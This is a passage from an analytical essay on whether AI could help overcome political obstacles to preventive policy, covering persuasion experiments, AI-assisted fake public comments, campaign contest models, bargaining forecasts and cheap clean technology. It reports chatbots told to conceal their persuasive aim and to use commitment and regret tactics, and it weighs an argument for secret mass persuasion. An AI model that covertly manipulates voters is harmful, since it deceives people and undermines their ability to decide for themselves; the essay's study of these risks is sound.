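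Prevention often costs people more than a pound. A miner may lose his job, and a commuter with an old diesel car may pay hundreds of euros a year. No experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people to accept losses like these. There is reason to expect a much smaller effect, if only because these people have already thought about the question for longer than 14 minutes.

### From a conversation to a vote

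Suppose a chatbot raises support for a climate law by 10 percentage points among the people it talks to, reaches 20% of voters, and half the effect fades before the vote. Support in the whole electorate then rises by

10 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 1 point

If only 14% of the effect survives, as in the ten-month follow-up, the gain is about 0.3 points.

A one-point shift can change the result only of a close vote. The two carbon-pricing proposals that Washington State voters rejected fell nine and seven points short of a majority. In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law to cut carbon emissions, with 51.6% against and 48.4% in favor. A chatbot like the one in the example would have had to reach about a third of those voters to reverse the result.

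Reaching that many people is probably the hardest step. In a country with 50 million voters, 20% is 10 million people, and at 14 minutes each they would spend more than two million hours discussing climate law with a chatbot. The computing would be cheap, but the participants in the experiments were paid for their time. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) considered both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it, and concluded that chatbots did not yet offer much more scope for mass persuasion than ordinary campaigning. Newer models are better at getting people to accept a message. In two experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

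Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that built a preference for prevention into its assistant would already have an audience, but it would also be deciding which side of a political question the public hears.

### Supporters who do nothing

The surveys on disaster preparedness found that many preventive measures are already popular with people who never act on their views, so changing opinions may not be the most useful thing an AI could do.

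In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. One petition called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war, and another asked banks to stop fuelling the climate crisis. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and a different mix of petitions.

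Chatbots that relied on facts about the issue changed opinions the most but collected the fewest signatures. Conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the cause, but mostly won signatures from people who already did. Diffuse beneficiaries are usually existing supporters who would like a safer world but don't get round to writing to anyone about it. An AI that got even a few of them to act could weaken the advantage that concentrated losers have.

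Politicians know that signing a petition takes only a minute, though, and they may also stop taking such signals seriously once AI can produce them in bulk. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

### Do governments follow public opinion?

Two treaties on nuclear testing show that a policy can fail despite strong public support. In September 1963, polls put American support for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water at around 80%, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In 1999, polls found similar support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it. The earlier treaty was less restrictive, since it allowed underground tests. It also had the support of Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican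 leader, who had been sceptical. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in 1999, opposed the later treaty.

Larger comparisons are also discouraging. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and found that, after accounting for the views of well-off Americans and organised interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no detectable influence on what the government did. Critics reply that average and well-off Americans agree on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate and means that average citizens often get what they want anyway. Even so, a one-point rise in public support may not change what a government does at all.

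Some politicians respond when they learn what their voters think. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a proposed tax rebate and sent the local results to a random selection of state legislators. Those legislators were more likely than their colleagues to vote as their districts wished. In a later, larger study, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 legislators a website showing opinion in their districts. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no better at judging what their voters wanted.

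Firms care about public opinion when it affects their sales or threatens them with regulation. But BP switched sides on carbon pricing in Washington State once the deal included free permits for refineries. The permits could explain the change even if no one at the company had changed their mind about the climate.

Changing a government's position by persuading its public is even harder when that government is foreign. If every voter in the EU wanted a charge on shipping emissions, the US government would still oppose it. Europeans could use chatbots to persuade Americans, but the US government would call that foreign interference, with some justification. A government that censors the internet could block the chatbots.

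### Persuading the people who decide

An AI could try to persuade politicians directly instead of the public. In the example of the treaty on a scale from 0 to 100, persuasion made no difference unless it moved the least willing actor, so one conversation with the right senator could have more effect than millions with voters.

The experiments provide little evidence about such a conversation. In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A senator on the relevant committee knows much more than either group. Her staff, donors and party leaders will also talk to her in the following days, and many of them will have an AI too.

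Still, legislators sometimes change their minds, as Dirksen did, and a vote can take place before the effect of a conversation fades. An AI might be most useful with a politician who has no strong interest either way and has a doubt that evidence can resolve. It would probably do little to persuade one whose seat depends on a coal region, unless it proposed a better deal for the region.

### Informing, manipulating and consent

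It seems plainly acceptable for an AI to tell a voter what a flood defence costs and how many homes it protects, but not to frighten her with invented casualties. Much of what a persuasive AI does falls between these cases. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, offers one way to draw the line. It describes manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses and so undermines her ability to decide for herself.

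By that standard, some of the methods in the petition experiments are questionable. The researchers told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Some chatbots led people through a series of small commitments or asked them to imagine regretting that they had not signed. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, an ethics panel had approved it, and the researchers explained everything afterwards. A voter who met the same chatbot in a campaign would have none of these protections.

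An AI that persuades people with facts may still not inform them. Nobody can check thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour, and true claims can mislead if the speaker leaves out the ones that count against her. To inform people, an AI would have to give them the opposing case, slow down and cite its sources. It might still persuade them, since the slowed-down AI in the debater study was as persuasive as the best humans.

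The argument for persuading people secretly is that it could save many lives. If it reduced the chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save a million lives on average. Most people think it is right to lie to a murderer to save one life, so, the argument goes, it should also be right to mislead voters a little to save a million.

One answer is that the persuaders may be wrong about what prevents war. Supporters of disarmament and people who believe that larger arsenals keep the peace could both use this reasoning to justify a secret campaign, each sure that they were saving millions of lives. Voters deceived by both sides could no longer find out which was right. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that anyone who proposes a deception should be able to defend it publicly, in advance, to reasonable people, including those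 it would deceive. A secret campaign to change how a whole country votes would have trouble meeting that standard.

Secrecy may also gain very little. Lin and colleagues' participants knew what the chatbot was for, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it still shifted their views. Openness probably reduces a campaign's reach more than its persuasiveness, because some people will refuse to talk to a chatbot that announces its purpose. Suppose an open campaign would raise support for a treaty by 1 point and a secret one by 1.5, but discovery would lower support by 3 points. The secret campaign does better only if its chance of being discovered is below one in six, and a campaign of ten million conversations should expect a higher chance than that.

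In 2025 users of a debating forum on Reddit learned that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling them. Some were written as if by a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and newspapers exposed it in July 2011. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), estimate that child vaccination rates then fell by 23% to 39% in districts where support for Islamist parties was high, compared with districts where it was low. The CIA's ruse was espionage rather than persuasion, so a secret chatbot campaign might provoke a milder reaction. But it would damage trust in the people the public needs to believe when the next outbreak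 starts.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. People running a vaccination campaign could argue that it causes no harm, so the ban may not apply to it. Vargiu and Nai want rules that go further, including disclosure whenever people are talking to an AI and limits on its use in political outreach. These rules would hamper all campaigns, including those for prevention, but they might also make a campaign for prevention more believable. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT, when arguing for the consensus among economists, was less persuasive to people who saw it as politically biased.

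## What happens when opponents have equally good AI advisers?

In the persuasion experiments, each participant heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign, opponents such as oil firms, weapons ministries and rival parties can buy the same AI systems as the people campaigning for prevention. If an AI can find the best argument for a carbon price, it can also find the best one against it.

### A contest between two campaigns

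Economists often model a political fight as a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Gordon Tullock set out this model in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). Effort can mean money, staff time, research or anything else that influences the decision. If the opponents of a measure put in x and its supporters put in y, the opponents win with probability

x / (x + y)

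At 30 against 10, the opponents win 75% of the time. AI could change the odds in several ways:

| Effect of AI | Opponents' effort | Supporters' effort | Opponents' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Multiplies both by ten | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Lifts supporters to parity | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Adds 60 to each side | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| Multiplies opponents by ten and supporters by three | 300 | 30 | 91% |

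AI multiplies effort when it makes existing resources more productive. A trade association with 30 lobbyists, a list of sympathetic voters and private data on its members' costs gives an AI more to work with than a volunteer group does. The effect is more like addition when AI supplies something anyone can buy for the same small sum, such as a competent legal draft, which helps the volunteers far more than a fuel company that already employs lawyers.

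Full parity is unlikely because it would require AI to help supporters while doing almost nothing for opponents. More likely, the two sides would become nearly equal in writing and analysis but remain unequal in access to officials and money to reach voters. Even at parity, supporters of a new measure usually have to win at every veto point. With three independent veto points and a 50% chance at each, they would have a 12.5% chance overall.

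In Tullock's model, each side also chooses how much effort to make. If AI cuts the cost of campaigning to a tenth for both sides, each campaigns ten times as much, spends the same amount as before and has the same chance of winning, while officials have ten times as many letters to read.

Having an opponent with equally good AI may still change what a campaign aims for. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two rival elites that can both use AI to shape public opinion. Either one can easily win over an evenly divided public, but its rival can just as easily win it back. Supporters of a carbon price who expect opponents with good AI to take power next might therefore do better to build a large majority slowly than to win a vote with 51%.

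### The emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board rejected two rules for gas furnaces and water heaters by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* The rules would have set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The district expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

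Public records show that the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). After the article appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign but, citing confidentiality agreements, would not explain how the company had produced them. Nobody has established how many of the comments AI wrote.

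Some of the supposed senders may not have known about the letters. The district contacted a small sample and got five replies. Two people confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Campaigners calling for a criminal investigation, in the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), describe this as a majority of respondents. Three of five is a majority, but even if those five were typical, the share of unauthorised letters could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten. He says his company contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4% of them would have had to respond to produce the letters, which is plausible for a genuine campaign.

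The emails may not have decided the vote either. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. But Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, says that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, objected that the rules would raise appliance prices. Two changed votes would have reversed the result. Klink did not say who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

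A similar fight near San Francisco ended differently. In 2023 the air district there adopted a rule to phase out gas water heaters. This year an advocacy group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI, and the company sent at least 85 letters asking for more economic studies before the rule took effect. Ten residents denied sending letters that carried their names. The journalist Miranda Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign. The council did not answer her questions about what the money was for.

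On 4 November 2026 the board kept the rule but moved its start to January 2028 and made allowances for low-income households. Sierra Club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026) credits the group's supporters, who signed 9,394 petitions, made 10,000 phone calls and sent 146 people to speak or show support in person. This is a campaigner's account of its own victory. The district's staff had already recommended a one-year delay in the spring, so the opponents also got part of what they wanted.

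### Who gains from cheap organising?

Cheap organising should most help large groups whose members each gain a little from a policy, as in Krier's coalitions of AI agents. The petition experiments offer some support for this, because most of the people who signed already agreed with the cause. But industries can also pay to organise people who would each lose a little. In Southern California, an experienced consultant used cheap organising to mobilise households that would each have paid slightly more for a heater.

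Ordinary people also take part in American rule-making, though rarely in a form officials can use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments on federal rules related to AI. Of the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% came from individuals, and most of the rest were form letters. Earlier research found that comments this short seldom contain much substance. An AI could help someone turn a complaint into a detailed technical submission.

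Officials pay attention to detailed submissions. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies and used language models to match them with the rules the agencies adopted. Agencies took wording from 26% of the matched comments about provisions they added to a rule, and from 11% of those about provisions they changed. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, but it suggests that one precise paragraph may influence a rule more than thousands of copies of the same letter.

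AI systems don't yet write such paragraphs very well. When models generated feedback on proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of it matched what human commenters had said, and it contained fewer citations and less first-hand experience. Most of the models also agreed more with government and industry than with other commenters. They overlapped with as much as 68% of the government's claims but as little as 26% of labour unions' claims. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the difference, so a union and an oil company that bought the same system would not get equal help from it.

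The choice of AI system also matters. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents represented simulated people in discussions about a shared budget. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 brought the group's budget closer to what their clients wanted than agents on four other models did, and those on Mistral Large had the least influence. The other three models did not differ significantly. A campaign with a good but not outstanding adviser may therefore be at only a small disadvantage. Hackenburg and colleagues are more worried, and warn that access to the most powerful AI could let a campaign beat rivals who have a stronger case.

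### Does the truth have an advantage?

If it is easier to argue well for a true claim than for a false one, giving both sides equally good advisers should give an advantage to whichever side is right. Tests with one persuader at a time have found little sign that true claims are easier to argue for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

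When instructed to use only accurate arguments, the AI raised belief in the conspiracy theories by only about 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. This advantage for the truth depended on the instruction, so an opponent willing to mislead would choose a system without it. Many opponents of prevention also have accurate arguments. Opponents of the heater rules, for instance, did not need false evidence to claim that the rules would raise prices.

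People don't readily learn from experience which adviser to trust, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI advised participants on questions about science, logic and probability. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an always-accurate AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one did so no more often. Voters seldom get such quick feedback on a climate law or a treaty.

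Hearing both sides works better than hearing one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two AI systems argued opposite sides and answered questions. In others, a single AI argued for a randomly chosen side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptics also improved after debates, but their advantage over sceptics who had heard one adviser could have been due to chance.

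Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with little-known scientific and technological developments. On questions with two possible answers, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, so people were still wrong more than two times in five. A single adviser made no significant difference. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This result may be more relevant to a legislative committee than the results for individuals.

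Politics rarely provides the conditions of these debates, in which both sides had equal space, the judges heard both, and each claim had a known answer. In a campaign, one side can buy more attention or speak last, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that speaking second gives an AI debater an advantage. An opponent can also make an AI less persuasive by calling it biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a short message calling ChatGPT biased against the participant's party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. A debate can establish how many asthma cases a rule would prevent, but board members still have to decide whether preventing them is worth a more expensive heater.

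### Can shared forecasts end a fight early?

Some fights last because each side expects to win. Suppose two sides dispute something worth S. Side A thinks it would win with probability p_A, side B thinks it would win with probability p_B, and fighting on would cost them c_A and c_B. They can settle only if

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ (c_A + c_B) / S

Suppose A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 5. If A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts its own at 50%, A will not accept less than 65 and B will not give up more than 55, so they fight. If both believed a forecast that gave A a 60% chance, A would accept anything above 55 and B would give up anything below 65, so they could settle and avoid the cost of fighting. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative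 strength.

A field experiment in Mexico City supports the idea. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) gave workers and employers in Mexico's largest labour court personalised predictions of how their cases would end. Settlement rates doubled and cases took less time, but only when the worker was there to hear the prediction. The prediction made no difference when only the worker's lawyer heard it, perhaps because the lawyer gained from letting the case continue or did not pass the prediction on.

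Lobbyists and trade associations can have similar motives. If an AI forecast that a coal plant would close within five years whatever its owners did, the miners might want to negotiate for retraining while they still had something to offer. A lobbyist who earns a monthly fee for fighting the closure would have less reason to tell them about the forecast. An AI that advised the miners directly could help them more than one that advised their representatives.

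Forecasts for treaties will also be harder to make and to share. An AI can predict a court's ruling from many past cases, but it would have only a handful of precedents for an arms control negotiation. A weapons ministry's best forecast of a war depends on secrets that it can't show its rival. Two rival ministries with excellent AIs but different secret data could both still expect to win, and having such good advisers might make them more confident than before.

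### Waiting for the other side to give in

A fight can also drag on when both sides know that they will have to settle. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, models a country that has to close a budget deficit. The group that gives in first pays the larger share of the new taxes, but inflation hurts everyone until one does. Each group knows how much it is suffering from the delay but not how much the other is, so both hold out, hoping the other will give in first. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. It ends when the group that suffers more from the delay gives in, often on terms that were available at the start.

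Suppose two regions need a flood barrier that costs 100. The region that gives in pays 70 and the other pays 30, so holding out successfully saves 40. If a month without the barrier costs a region 2, waiting another month is worthwhile if the other region has more than a 5% chance (2/40) of giving in that month.

Better advice could end the delay or prolong it. Suppose one region loses 2 for each month of delay and the other loses 5. The first could hold out for 20 months before its losses exceeded the 40 it hoped to gain, and the second for only 8. If an AI told both regions these figures and they believed it, the second would have no reason to wait, because it would expect to lose anyway. But the second region has good reason to keep its figure secret, and its own AI could help it seem able to hold out longer than it can. AI could also reduce the losses from waiting, for instance by running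 a region's publicity campaign for less money. If the first region's monthly loss fell from 2 to 1, holding out for another month would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the other region giving in that month was above 2.5%.

An adviser could also propose dividing the bill equally, so that neither region would gain by waiting. Alesina and Drazen found that the more unequal the division, the longer the expected delay. A region confident of outlasting the other would still prefer to pay 30.

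The talks on sharing pathogens and vaccines resemble this model. Most governments say they want an agreement, each bloc wants the other to give way on binding contracts, and delay does them little harm until an outbreak begins. If both blocs believed a warning, each would see more harm in waiting, and that could shorten the talks more than a better draft would.

Gas companies in Southern California, by contrast, benefit from delay, because each year without new rules is another year of selling gas to heat homes and water. Even a perfect forecast that they would eventually lose would give them no reason to give in sooner.

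## Does cheaper technology remove the need for agreement?

Suppose a gas heater costs $3,000 over its lifetime and an electric heat pump costs $4,000. Getting households to switch takes a rule or a subsidy, and opponents such as gas companies can lobby against either one for years. If an AI designed a heat pump that cost $2,500, each household would save $500 by switching. The air-quality board would not need to vote, and gas companies could not lobby millions of households into buying the more expensive heater.

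Cheaper technology is probably the best reply to the claim that superhuman AI would leave the political obstacles in place. If a safe option is cheap enough, millions of separate purchases replace one collective decision, and nobody has to trust a rival or compensate the losers. Amodei expects AI to make this happen for much of climate policy. It works only if whoever makes the choice also gets the saving, and if no government raises the price again.

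### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good example of technology and a treaty working together. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

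The evidence was still incomplete when two dozen countries signed the protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Scientists did not confirm that chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole until about two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it.

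The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the country would still gain about $1.4 trillion, about 65 times the cost, if it alone made the cuts. The estimates are uncertain because they count lives saved as late as 2165, but the cuts would have been worthwhile even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold.

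In the example with 100 countries, this means a cost below 1, where each country gains by cutting alone. Rich countries with many fair-skinned people were in roughly that position, but India and China were not, because they expected fewer skin cancers and wanted millions more families to own fridges.

Two parts of the treaty changed the incentives for countries like these. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later stopped buying from them products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. In 1990 members created a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has now joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

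### Would the science or the chemistry have been enough?

Science alone led to some action against CFCs. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, when the main evidence was still a theory and laboratory measurements. But most of Europe did not adopt a full ban, and world production began rising again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

Lower costs alone would have been enough to replace CFCs in some products. Spray cans could use cheap hydrocarbons instead, and some electronics firms saved money by no longer cleaning circuit boards with CFCs. But the substitutes for fridges and air conditioners cost several times as much, and customers would not have chosen them without a ban.

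Regulation also helped produce the substitutes for CFCs. Du Pont, the largest CFC maker, had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when new US limits began to look unlikely. It started again in 1986, as the treaty talks approached, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. An AI chemist might have cut the five years to one, but Du Pont would still have needed a reason to build the factories.

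Du Pont also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it could sell the replacements. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel blamed CFCs for ozone loss worldwide, the company promised to stop making them. Better evidence seems to have mattered more at this stage than in 1987, because governments already had a treaty they could tighten.

The effects of the trade restrictions are harder to separate from those of the fund. Barrett gives much of the credit to the restrictions, which made staying out costly. But China and India joined only after governments created the fund, which suggests the threat of restrictions alone was not enough for them. A cheaper substitute for CFCs would have reduced what the fund had to pay, and one cheaper than CFCs themselves would have made both the fund and the restrictions unnecessary.

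The protocol's later history shows that profitable substitutes can also help an agreement win votes. Many of the replacement chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to phase them down too. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American chemical companies supported it because they expected to sell the next generation of refrigerants.

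### Solar panels and batteries

Clean energy is a larger test, and its prices have fallen much further than those of CFC substitutes. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), found that electricity from new solar farms cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that began operating in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant.

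Batteries matter because solar panels don't produce power at night. According to BloombergNEF's Colin McKerracher, the average price of a battery pack fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. In 2026 it rose 5% after inflation, to $117, only the second annual increase since 2010. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall over the long term, but more gradually.

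Buyers have responded without waiting for a treaty. The world added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024. Renewables supplied nearly 34% of the world's electricity and coal 33%, the first time in more than a century that coal came second, according to AP (2026). The COP31 climate summit in Turkey ended in November 2026 without an overall agreement, after a dispute over fossil fuels. Meanwhile, a rooftop solar installer in Bangkok was fully booked through February.

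This supports the view that cheap technology can replace agreement, but politics played a large part in making the panels cheap. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power from 2000, which gave manufacturers a market long before solar could compete. China then subsidised enormous factories. Neither government needed the rest of the world's consent, so a few countries can pay for a technology that everyone later buys out of self-interest. Madhura Joshi of the think tank E3G told AP that the Paris Agreement also helped by giving countries clearer goals.

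Local rules still affect the price. Solar power costs $62 per megawatt-hour in the United States and $65 in Germany, compared with $36 in China. Dardour and colleagues attribute the gap to permitting delays, slow grid connections and the cost of labor and non-panel equipment. Higher borrowing costs also help explain why solar electricity did not get cheaper in 2025, even though solar farms became about 6% cheaper to build. If an AI invented a better panel, lenders could still distrust a risky government, and a county could still refuse to approve a power line.

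### Have emissions fallen?

Fossil-fuel emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The fall is partly due to the conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for oil tankers. Emissions from oil fell 1.9% as prices rose. The climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré expects a rebound when the oil tensions end, Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports. Total carbon dioxide emissions, which include those from deforestation, are still rising.

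Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles should avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions in 2026, about two-thirds of the extra emissions from rising energy demand (CSIRO's *Global carbon budget*, 2026). Clean energy would have to grow about one and a half times as fast to offset all of them.

The effect is clearest where clean technology is cheapest. In 2025 greenhouse gas emissions fell slightly in the power sector and rose in every other sector, Argus Media reports. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that clean electricity could cut about 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. Aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming produce the other 40%, and cleaner options there still tend to cost more. An AI that discovered cheaper fuels or materials could make the most difference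 in these sectors. AI is also increasing electricity demand, and data centres have helped cause a shortage of gas turbines. That shortage has roughly doubled the cost of building a gas power station, which makes renewables cheaper by comparison.

### Subsidies that had to create their own defenders

Organised opponents had repeatedly defeated carbon prices, so in 2022 the US Congress tried subsidies instead. The Inflation Reduction Act gave tax credits to people who bought electric cars and solar panels, and to companies that built clean power stations or battery factories. No Republican voted for it. Its supporters hoped that the factories would create jobs in Republican districts, and that the people who benefited would then defend the law. Most of the announced factory investment did go to Republican districts.

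By March 2025, 21 House Republicans had signed a letter asking their leaders to protect the energy credits. Four months later, almost all of them voted for a law that ended many of those credits. The repeal was part of a much larger law that extended tax cuts, which Republicans wanted more than the credits. It saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which helped pay for the tax cuts.

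| Tax credit | What the July 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric cars | Ended it on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels | Ended it on 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Ended it unless building started by 4 July 2026 or the farm opens by the end of 2027 |
| Battery storage, nuclear and geothermal power | Kept it into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese suppliers |
| Factories making clean-energy parts | Mostly kept it, but ended it early for wind parts |
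| Carbon capture | Kept it |

Consumer credits ended within months, while several credits for organised industries survived. That fits Olson's theory better than the hope that beneficiaries of every kind would defend the law. Senators from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, also helped win the extra year for projects that began construction by July 2026. So the subsidies created some defenders, but most of the factories were new or unfinished, and three years may have been too short for them to gain much influence.

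The low cost of renewable energy survived the US change of government better than the subsidies did. US renewable energy reached a new record, according to Carbon Brief's *Oil surges on Middle-East turmoil* (2026), and the Energy Transitions Commission concludes that federal policy has kept the US transition from speeding up but has not stopped it. But governments can make cheap goods expensive. Battery pack prices rose 16% in North America in 2026, partly because of tariffs, but fell 4% in Europe.

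### Vaccines without a buyer

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions for the body's cells to make a piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise it. Their main advantage in a pandemic is speed. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later.

In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards worth about $766 million for Moderna to develop mRNA vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains. In August it began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, claimed that the vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Protection against catching COVID-19 does fade within months, but the vaccines protected people much better against severe illness and death,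 which matters most in a pandemic.

A better or cheaper vaccine would not necessarily have saved the projects. Few people will pay for a vaccine against a pandemic that hasn't started, so companies depend on governments to fund the trials. Even if an AI could design a vaccine in an afternoon, a government would still have to be willing to test and buy it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, later offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of a bird flu vaccine, about 7% of what the United States had cancelled.

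### What a lower price can't settle

| Kind of measure | Example | Does a lower price settle it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing something people already buy | New power stations, cars | Mostly | Grids, affordable loans, open trade |
| Paying for something that earns the buyer nothing | Carbon removal, mask stockpiles | Rarely | Someone willing to pay |
| Retiring something that still earns money | Coal power stations | Partly | Compensation or a legal closure date |
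| Limiting weapons | Warhead ceilings | No | Trust |

Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it. The geographer Julia Pongratz says in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) that new methods of doing this remove as much in a year as fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. That is about 2 million tonnes. Suppose again that removing a tonne is worth $100 to the world and $10 to the country that pays for it. If AI cut the cost from $300 to $50, removal would become worthwhile for the world, but no country would gain by paying for it alone unless the cost fell below $10. Between $10 and $100, countries would still need an agreement, and in the example with 100 countries, a lower cost made the stable treaty smaller.

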